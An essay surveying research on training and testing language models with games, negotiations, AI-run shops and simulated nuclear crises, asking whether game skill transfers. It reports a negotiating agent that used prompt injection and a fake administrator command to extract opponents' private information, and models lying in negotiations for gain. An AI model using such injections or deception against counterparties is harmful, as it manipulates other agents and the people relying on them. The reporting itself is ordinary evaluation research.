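Good Start Labs, a company that trains AI models to play games, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the model's performance then rose by over 10 per cent on other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle. The model also did better on Tau2, which tests customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial work such as monitoring equipment. Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy and customer support both require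 keeping track of context while requests and priorities shift.

The article shows the gains on Tau2 and AssetOpsBench only in a graph, and its text gives no scores from before or after the training. Duffy also has a commercial interest in the result because he runs Good Start Labs, which makes game-based training data for leading AI developers. The company began inside Every, the outlet that published his article, and had raised $3.6 million by October 2025, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025).

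Good Start Labs has released a Diplomacy-trained version of Qwen3-235B, which may be the one it tested. The company's *Diplomacy RL* reports that this model played France in 3,184 short games against six copies of Grok-4-fast, which were not being trained. France starts with three supply centres. The model's average rose from 3.93 centres at the start of training to 4.87 at the end, which is real progress but far from mastery of Diplomacy. Training stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates, and the company did not test the model on games separate from training.

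The model may have improved at customer support because it had practised using software tools, rather than because it had learned strategy. It played by calling 12 tools, for example to read the map, send a message or submit orders, and it lost reward whenever it wrote a call incorrectly. Customer-support agents also use tools. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) trained a different model on simulated office work, with no strategy game, and its score on the retail part of Tau2 rose by 7.4 per cent. To separate the two explanations, the company could have trained another copy for just as long on a task with the same tools but no opponents. Duffy's article mentions no such comparison.

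### What grew during Diplomacy training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined two Diplomacy training runs of about 3,200 games each, played in the harness that Duffy and colleagues built. The model's play improved in one run and stalled in the other. Three of the paper's six authors work at Good Start Labs, and the runs' settings match those of the released model.

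The researchers fed transcripts of the games to another language model, Gemma 3, and analysed its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks the activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as "empire". The researchers looked for features that became more or less active as training went on, and a language model named these and grouped similar ones. Separately, they had language models summarise the games and suggest what had changed.

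Some of the changes look like strategy. The model became more aggressive in its diplomacy and built more alliances against Germany, which is a reasonable plan for France as Germany's neighbour. But the plan may work only against Grok-4-fast, since the opponents never changed and the model could learn their particular weaknesses.

Other changes look like quirks. The model increasingly spoke as Napoleon and used royal titles. The reward was not based on either habit, and there is no evidence that they helped. Diplodocus was trained with a penalty that kept it close to human play, but this model had no similar penalty for straying from the original model, so habits that did no harm could become more common.

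Late in training the model also began to send the same message more than once. The reward explains why. In each phase of the game, the model received a point for every centre gained and 0.2 points for every centre above three. It also received 0.02 points for every message sent in a movement phase. At the last update its average reward was 7.01, with 4.87 centres, or 1.87 more than at the start. Even if it had held all of these from the first of the ten phases, they would have earned only

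$$1.87+10\times0.2\times1.87\approx5.6$$

The other 1.4 points equal the reward for sending 70 messages a game. Unless the model often held more centres in mid-game than at the end, about a fifth of its reward came from sending messages. It also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned no reward.

The clearest difference between the two runs was that only the model in the successful run learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. This difference appeared at the sixth update, three updates before the rewards diverged. Learning to operate the interface was therefore an important part of improving at Diplomacy here, which makes tool use a more plausible explanation for the gain on Tau2.

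Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they had found were useful. They added ten of them, including coalition building and returning favours, to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose by 14.2 per cent, from 38.2 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games in each condition, but they describe ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.06. The test also can't show which behaviours helped, or whether any would help outside Diplomacy.

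### SPIRAL: self-play on small games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, replaced the fixed opponents with self-play. They trained language models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker), and Simple Negotiation (in which players trade resources such as wood and gold). At each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then its move. The only reward was the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

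One seat is often better than the other, so the method compares each result with the average for that seat:

$$A=R-b_{G,p}$$

Here $R$ is the result, $b_{G,p}$ is the running average result for player $p$ in game $G$, and $A$ is the adjusted result used to train the model. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. When the average was not subtracted, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

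Liu and colleagues trained five models in this way and gave them eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. They compared the results with those of models that had learned to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
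| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that the games partly taught habits that a model usually picks up from other training, such as working step by step and giving an answer in the required form. Qwen3-4B-Base also had some very basic things to learn, since before self-play it did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program that chose its moves at random.

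The results on the games themselves support the same conclusion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 4B model trained on all three games won 59.5 per cent of the time, averaged over those games and three new ones, while Liu and colleagues' instruction-tuned comparison model won 57.6 per cent. At Simple Negotiation, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2 per cent, the model trained on negotiation alone won 39.1 per cent, and the model trained on all three games won 33.2 per cent. At Truth and Deception, one of the new games, the model trained on all three games won 84.0 per cent and the instruction-tuned model won 75.5 per cent.

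Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned more than the mechanics of the games, because training against fixed opponents helped less than self-play. Random opponents didn't help, and a model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved less on the tests even as its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5 per cent. They conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces a model to reason instead of exploiting fixed habits. This is plausible, but self-play may also have helped more because one side usually wins, whereas a model that loses every game at first gets little information from its results.

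The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for habits of reasoning in the model's games and mathematics solutions to see which carried over. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, probably because few exam problems require it. Working through cases, the habit that carried over best, is useful for almost any problem, with or without an opponent.

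### Stratagem: rewarding how a model reasons

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that SPIRAL's reward is too crude. A model that wins a hand because it knows that a king beats a queen gets the same reward as one that wins by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each action, though only the second kind of reasoning is useful outside the card game. They also see the games' fixed rules as an obstacle, because a model can repeat the same shallow reasoning every turn, whereas each step in a mathematics problem can create a new problem to solve.

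Their remedy adds a judgement of the reasoning to the result of the game:

1. The model plays a game against itself, and the program calculates $A$ as in SPIRAL.
2. GPT-4 reads the transcript and gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of three qualities: use of general concepts, clear structure and reliance on principles. The weighted average is the transferability score $\varphi$.
3. GPT-4 also gives −1, 0 or 1 for whether the reasoning deepened during the game, adapted to events and stayed coherent. The weighted average is the evolution score $\psi$.
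4. The program combines the three numbers into a new lesson strength:

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A\,\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

5. Training makes the model's text more or less likely according to $A_{\text{mod}}$.

To save money, GPT-4 scores only some of the games, and the rest get the average score.

Suppose $A$ is 1 for a win. If the model reasoned in general terms and its reasoning improved during the game, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ might both be 0.8, and the win would count as 0.96. If it won with a rule of thumb and its reasoning never changed, both scores could be zero, and it would learn nothing from the win. But the multiplication also means, oddly, that a loss counts almost fully against a model that reasoned in general terms and hardly at all against one that followed a rule of thumb. Only $\psi$ rewards good reasoning regardless of the result.

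Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games. They also reran SPIRAL with its published code and tested a version of their method without $\psi$. The last column shows the average score on the same eight tests Liu and colleagues used.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game training | 10.0% | 50.0% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| SPIRAL, rerun | 10.0% | 45.0% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
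| Stratagem without $\psi$ | 13.3% | 52.5% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Stratagem | 20.0% | 60.0% | 38.2% | 43.3% |

AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Each part of the method seems to help, which supports the diagnosis that winning alone is a poor training signal. But some of the differences are small in absolute terms. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the doubled score means six correct answers instead of three. The researchers also compared five settings for the weight on $\psi$ on the same tests, and the one they chose did best on most of them. This makes the final scores somewhat higher than they would be on fresh tests.

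The rerun of SPIRAL gained 4.4 points on average, compared with the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues had reported for the same model, and its AMC score fell. Stratagem's average is also slightly below the 44.5 per cent that Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL. One likely reason is the amount of training. Liu and colleagues used about 200 processor-hours, while Feng and colleagues used about 30, on an older type of processor. Stratagem may therefore be better than SPIRAL when training is limited, but the results don't show that it is better when both are trained for much longer.

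Stratagem also makes it harder to tell what the games contribute, because the small model learns what good reasoning looks like from scores given by GPT-4, a much larger model. Those scores might have worked just as well on transcripts of puzzles or homework. Feng and colleagues also had five people rate the reasoning. The raters preferred Stratagem's, but they judged the same qualities that GPT-4 had rewarded.

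Feng and colleagues also applied both methods to a version of the model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Stratagem beat SPIRAL on all five reported tests, by 0.3 to 7.5 points. Feng and colleagues give no scores for this version before game training, so the comparison cannot show whether the games improved it.

### From exam questions to opponents

Training on games can evidently improve a model's answers to exam questions. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a model which takes images as input did better on mathematics tests after training on simple arcade games such as Snake, which need no insight into an opponent.

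These tests are weak evidence of skill at bargaining or rivalry, because their questions have fixed answers that a program can check. A model solving a mathematics problem doesn't face a rival who can see through its plan and respond. Tau2 is only slightly closer to a strategic contest, since a customer who wants to change an order is not usually trying to outwit the agent. Simple Negotiation has an opponent, but it is zero-sum. A model trained on it could learn to treat every gain for the other side as a loss, which would hurt it in talks where both sides can benefit.

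*EngineLab* shows that experience with one game can hurt play in another when the aim changes. It used a simple learning program to transfer strategies between seven variants of chess, covering all 42 ordered pairs. Starting with a strategy from a similar variant helped, but a strategy from a variant with the opposite aim reliably hurt.

The closest test of transfer between strategic tasks comes from Microsoft. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a small language model on each of six tasks, including dividing items, haggling over a price, negotiating a job offer and arranging a meeting, then tested every copy on all six. Training on a task improved performance on others with a similar structure, and training on one task that had several issues to settle helped with nearly all the rest. Training on tasks with an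 unusual structure did not help with any others.

A model that combined the separate skills averaged 0.627 across the six tasks, about the same as the far larger GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). This result and *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains a model directly on bargaining outcomes, are good evidence for practising the task itself. But if skill at one kind of bargaining does not always carry over to another, there is less reason to expect skill at a board game to carry over to bargaining.

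A program that learns to negotiate without competitors can fail when it faces them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiating program trained only on isolated one-to-one talks. When other programs competed with it for scarce customers, the share of talks that ended in a match collapsed. A version trained with competitors avoided this problem but failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

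Current models do not show a single strategic skill that works everywhere. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten language models play 22 social games and found that none was best at every game. They also let models reflect on games against themselves and write down strategies for later use, which helped some models in some games but not others.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on poker or Diplomacy makes a model better at bargaining with people. A good experiment would train two copies of a capable instruction-tuned model, one on the game and the other for as long on a task with the same tools and amount of writing but no opponents. Both would then negotiate with people who had something to lose, over matters that neither copy had practised. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since Yan and colleagues saw one run succeed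 and another fail.

The parts of this experiment already exist. The Diplomacy training that Yan and colleagues studied cost about $30,000. *PieArena* (2026) had students on a negotiation course bargain with language models and recorded 89 complete sessions in one of its exercises.

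## Wargames, bargaining and business: contests with weaker scores

Bargaining, running a business and managing an international crisis are closer to open-world contests than poker is, but researchers have found something to score in each. In a sale, the score is the price the two parties agree on. In business, it is profit, which depends on customers, suppliers and rivals. In a wargame, a referee or the scenario's author decides what each move leads to, and therefore who wins.

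### Haggling between models

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over goods from a catalogue of 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller has a secret minimum price $s$ and the buyer a secret maximum $b$. They take turns for up to ten rounds, and each can send messages, look up past prices, make or answer an offer, or walk away. The program records offers separately from messages, so it is clear which prices are binding.

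If they agree on a price $p$, the score is each side's share of the gain from trade:

$$\text{seller's share}=\frac{p-s}{b-s},\qquad\text{buyer's share}=\frac{b-p}{b-s}$$

For example, if the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $90 gives the seller three quarters of the $40 difference. The researchers can calculate this share only because they set both limits.

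Five models each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In a third of them, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal. The table covers the other two thirds and counts failed talks as zero.

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
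|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers probably did better because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs, then came down quickly. With a minimum of $60, o3 would open at about $182. If it then gave up its average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round, its next prices would be $115, $85 and $71. A buyer with a maximum of $100 could accept $85, leaving o3 with 62 per cent of the gain. o3 still closed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals as a seller, so opening high lost it few of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share and the fewest deals.

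Some of o3's success came from its opponents' mistakes. In 11.5 per cent of the negotiations where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 for less than its own minimum price. The models' instructions also included expert advice to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so they didn't have to discover the winning approach themselves. The tournament included no people, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

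Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Yale University promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among "five leading models". The numbers match those of this tournament, and four of the tournament paper's five authors work at Yale, so this is almost certainly the same study and not new evidence.

### What a failed negotiation is worth

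Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned by reinforcement from the reward

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}}+0.5\,R_{\text{execution}}+0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}}+R_{\text{utility}}$$

The first two terms reward commands that the program can read and run. The third penalises inconsistency, such as accepting an offer worse than one the model has already refused. The last is the model's share of the gain, which is zero if the talks fail.

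The two stages of training, imitation and reinforcement learning, had opposite effects. When the 8B model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the gain from 22.4 to 40.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.4 per cent. As a seller, the 14B model closed 97.3 per cent of possible deals before training, 49.3 per cent after imitation and 99.0 per cent after reinforcement learning.

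When no good deal was possible, the 8B seller made losing deals with o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained against, 4 per cent of the time before training. The rate fell to 0.25 per cent after imitation and rose to 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, because its last term gave a model zero for selling at a loss, the same as for sensibly walking away.

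Closing more deals still made sense for the 14B seller, though. After reinforcement learning, it reached a deal in 99.0 per cent of cases and kept 40.2 per cent of the gain from those deals, or about 40 per cent across all cases. To match that with half as many deals, it would have needed a share of about 80 per cent, which no version of the model came close to. A real seller with other buyers waiting might still prefer to hold out, because walking away would then be worth more than zero. Even in a task this simple, the researchers had to decide what a failed negotiation was worth, and their choice shaped what the models learned.

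### Friendly agents and firm ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions instead of models. In a competition, 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and bargained with each other over a tenancy, a job and the price of a chair. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports more than 180,000 for the version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

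The researchers judged agents on the value they claimed, the value the two sides created together, the number of turns they took and the impression they left on the other side. The last is an attempt to measure something the price doesn't reflect.

Agents instructed to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals, and in talks over several issues they earned more points on average. But they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly as an accommodating buyer, but probably because it gave way on price. An agent can be friendly and still refuse to lower its demands.

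The overall winner worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers, which is also standard advice for people. Another successful agent relied on prompt injection, text written to make another model follow its commands, to ask opponents for their private information. People would probably see through this, and through the fake administrator's command that worked on Mistral-Small in Diplomacy.

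### Human opponents and real money

*PieArena* matched GPT-5 against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In an exercise about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 per cent of the gain over 68 sessions. In a job negotiation with several issues, it averaged 46.2 per cent over 40 sessions, and the students' small lead could easily be due to chance.

The property result is not clear-cut, because GPT-5 always played the buyer against a student seller, and no students played this exercise against each other. If the exercise favours buyers, part of GPT-5's lead came from its role. In the job negotiation, roles were assigned at random, but the students had just received coaching for that kind of task.

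In a different job negotiation exercise, pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 96 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 87 per cent for 23 pairs of students. Copies of one model may negotiate unusually well with each other, so this does not show that GPT-5 would reach such good deals with a human partner.

In *PieArena*, a language model also judged how often each negotiator lied and what reputation it would earn. In talks between models, a negotiator that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent got about 1.9 percentage points more of the gain, while one whose reputation was one standard deviation better got about 1.8 points less. The score in a one-off exercise leaves out what a liar loses later, when others check its every claim or refuse to deal with it.

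Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained among themselves for a week without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, and only one of them was real. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was selling, and cost $2.45 less when Opus was buying. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. The employees did not notice them, and rated the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05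 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with fair in the middle.

The parallel markets let the researchers come close to replaying the same negotiations, because programs did all the bargaining and could start again from the same instructions, whereas a human haggler would remember the first attempt. The experiment did not compare the agents with employees who bargained for themselves. An agent could also pay a fair price for a poor purchase, as when one bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had.

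Other agents have failed at simpler parts of the job. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. In the same research, sellers whose agents were weaker than the buyers' made up to 14 per cent less profit than sellers whose agents were equally capable.

Automated bargaining did well in some settings before chatbots. Bergemann and colleagues cite Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained agents on past eBay negotiations. Those agents outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. In 2022 Walmart adopted a program from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Human negotiators could not have handled these contracts one by one, so the program often took on contracts that nobody would otherwise have negotiated, rather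 than replacing a skilled human.

### Running a business for profit

Business already has a score in profit, but profit arrives slowly and varies a great deal. Suppose a shop makes an average of $50 a week, with a weekly standard deviation of $200. After $n$ weeks, the standard error of its average profit is 200 dollars divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so an average of $50 is two standard errors above zero only after 64 weeks. By then the shop's customers and competitors may have changed, and nobody can replay the 64 weeks.

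Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claudius, an agent based on Claude, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first the shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In a second phase, the shop rarely had a loss-making week and expanded to New York and London.

It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed many things at once. Claudius ran on newer models and got better tools, including one that showed what it had paid for its stock. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Its new manager, another copy of Claude, may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent under the manager, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

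Much of this work, such as finding a supplier or adding a margin to a price, involves little strategy. Claudius did worst when people were trying to outwit it. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg". After another suggestion, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected the company's chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the agents to be helpful made them act more like friends than traders. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one machine into giving away its entire stock.

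Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since given agents larger businesses to run. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. By September 2026, the news site SFGate had visited the store, found no customers and reported that it was losing money fast.

Reports on a café in Stockholm show how easy it is to misread early results. An agent based on Google's Gemini had run the café since mid-April 2026. On 12 May, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the café had taken $5,700 in sales, had spent more than $16,000 and was heading out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A new café can sell well and still lose money on its initial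 costs, so a month of accounts was not enough to tell which headline was right. Some of the spending was clearly a mistake, though, such as 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the leading models of late 2026 have also thought up businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. One, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

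GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A model that spent nothing would have beaten every entrant, so the ranking mainly reflects how little each model spent. Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours, and no people competed under the same rules, so the test is weak evidence about how the models compare with human entrepreneurs.

### Simulated nuclear crises

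Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could be different.

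Both sides' actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The program placed each option on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, without telling the opponent it was accidental.

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. These are the results, without the three games between copies of the same model:

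| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one. But the samples are small, and if deadlines made no difference to its chances, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear in about one in 16 such experiments. Deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effects of other scenario details.

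The models differed in how they used their signals. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had signalled. As in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the procedure itself may have made such mismatches more likely.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made a choice that was already extreme and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war.

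The simulation's rules determined which choices led to victory. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. A real government in Claude's position might have backed down, ignored the threat or struck first. Nobody knows how likely each response would be, but the simulation still had to produce a result. A model that wins such games has made choices that fit Payne's assumptions about how crises work. If the rules had counted any use of nuclear weapons as a defeat for both sides, the ranking might have been very different.

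The models' forecasts depend less on the author's rules, because Payne could compare them with what the opponent did. Average errors ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini. Some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a nuclear strike, but it did not predict the strike that followed. The opponents were all language models, so even these forecasts don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

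### What tests of foreign policy leave out

Comparisons with human experts measure how models behave more than how well they do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and failed to distinguish meaningfully between opponents with different characters. The last two are clearly weaknesses, but the aggression is harder to judge because no record of comparable nuclear crises is long enough to show that the experts' level of aggression is right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also examines models' tendencies, in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

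Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why better tests are hard to build. Several of their reasons, such as the enormous range of possible actions, also make foreign policy an open-world contest. They add that negotiations can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules, and that governments misrepresent what they want. A government may seek security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once. Weighing these goals is partly a political choice, so two competent judges could score the same agreement differently.

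Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026, mainly by title and abstract, and found 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Governments may have run other evaluations in secret. Most of the published work assesses the models themselves. Little of it examines how officials would use a model's advice, whether a hostile state could manipulate the system, or whether several governments relying on one model would make the same mistake.

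One proposal is to split foreign-policy work into limited tasks that researchers can test, and have people combine the results. A test could check, for example, whether a model summarises a treaty correctly or predicts how another country's parliament will vote. Models might come to beat experts at many such tasks. That would be useful, but it would not show that models could decide which concession to offer or when to leave a negotiation, because those decisions depend on combining the results.

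### Where models have outperformed experts

The best evidence comes from short encounters with a measurable result. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and professional canvassers, though persuasion is only one component of strategic skill. In price bargaining, GPT-5 did better than trained students. *PieArena* cites a 2011 study suggesting that such students do about as well as professional negotiators, but its own experiments included no professionals and no later dealings between the same parties.

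There is no comparable evidence for running a business. The published trials did not include a human competitor with the same budget. The agents lost money and were easily fooled, so there is little reason to think they would have beaten a good human competitor.

Nobody has shown that models handle crises between states better than experts do, and current wargames could not show it. If a model chose an option that the scenario's author had missed, the rules might not allow it or might score it as a mistake.

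## Which ingredients need a scored game, and which do not

The programs that beat top players shared several ingredients, and real contests lack only some of them. The last three systems in the table are general language models. In these tests, researchers scored the models but did not train them on the contest.

| System | Human data | Simulator | Outcome score | Search | Hidden facts | Language | Opponents beaten |
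|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus (six-player poker) | None, apart from testers' suggestions | Exact | Chips won | Yes | A probability for every pair of cards | None | Leading professionals |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | None | Exact | Win, draw or loss | Yes | A network guesses the hidden pieces | None | A four-time world champion |
| DORA (no-press Diplomacy) | None | Exact | Share of the score | Yes | Rivals' simultaneous orders | None | Leading players of the two-player version only |
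| Diplodocus (no-press Diplomacy) | Orders from human games | Exact | Share of the score | Yes | A range of assumed player types | None | Most of a tournament field |
| Cicero (full-press Diplomacy) | Orders and 12.9 million messages | Exact | Share of the score, for moves only | Yes | Predicts orders from private talks | Planned moves steer the messages | Most of an online league |
| GPT-5.5 (two-player poker) | General text | None | Chips, for grading | No | Reasoning in words | For reasoning only | None (it lost to a specialised program) |
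| GPT-6 Astra (Blood on the Clocktower) | General text | None | Wins, for grading | No | Reasoning in words | Free talk | Other language models |
| GPT-5 (property sale) | General text | None | Share of the gain, for grading | No | Reasoning in words | Free talk | Students on a negotiation course |

Pluribus, Ataraxos and DORA (in two-player Diplomacy) reached superhuman results without training on human games, but each had an exact simulator and an outcome score. Diplodocus and Cicero also needed data from human games, because they had to cooperate with people. The general language models used neither a simulator nor search, but they beat only other models or students.

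### Writing a contest down as a game

Someone without a simulator can try to make one. The most direct way is to describe the contest as a game and give it to a solver, a program that computes an equilibrium. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Pluribus with Noam Brown, has founded companies that apply this approach to defence. To use it, analysts must list what each side can do and observe, estimate the odds of chance events and give every possible ending a score.

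Suppose a navy has one patrol boat and two harbours, and an enemy can raid one of them. The analysts rate the damage from a raid on an unguarded harbour at 3 for harbour A and 1 for harbour B. A raid on a guarded harbour does no damage. If the navy guards A with probability $p$, a raid on A does average damage of $3(1-p)$ and a raid on B does average damage of $p$. The enemy will choose whichever is worse for the navy, so the navy should make them equal:

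$$3(1-p)=p,\quad\text{or}\quad p=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

Either raid then does average damage of 0.75.

The solver's guarantee holds only for the game the analysts wrote down. If a raid on B would actually do 2 damage, an enemy who knows this will raid B and do 1.5 damage on average, twice what the solver predicted. If the analysts forgot a third harbour, the enemy can raid it every time without ever meeting the boat.

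Some military problems suit this method because limits such as missile range or the number of boats constrain both sides, much as the rules of a game would. The enemy's aims are much harder to write down than these limits. Nobody seems to have publicly tested such plans against a real adversary, as Pluribus was tested in matches against poker professionals.

### Rules written by a language model

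A language model can do part of the analysts' work. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, the method has five steps:

1. The program plays five games at random and records them.
2. A language model reads the game's rules and the records, then writes code that computes the legal moves, the next position and the score.
3. Automatic tests compare the code's predictions with the records. The model corrects the code until it passes every test or runs out of attempts.
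4. If the game has hidden information, the model also writes code that guesses what could have happened out of sight.
5. During play, a search runs 1,000 simulations with this code before each move.

The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search using the real rules.

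The table shows the share of tests that the code passed in four of the five games with hidden information, on games that the model had not seen. The tests of hidden facts check whether the code's guesses fit what the player saw.

| Game | Rules | Hidden facts, if the training records reveal them | Hidden facts, if nobody ever reveals them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| Leduc poker (a small form of poker) | 99.8% | 100% | 97% |
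| Quadranto (invented for the study) | 100% | 99% | 95% |
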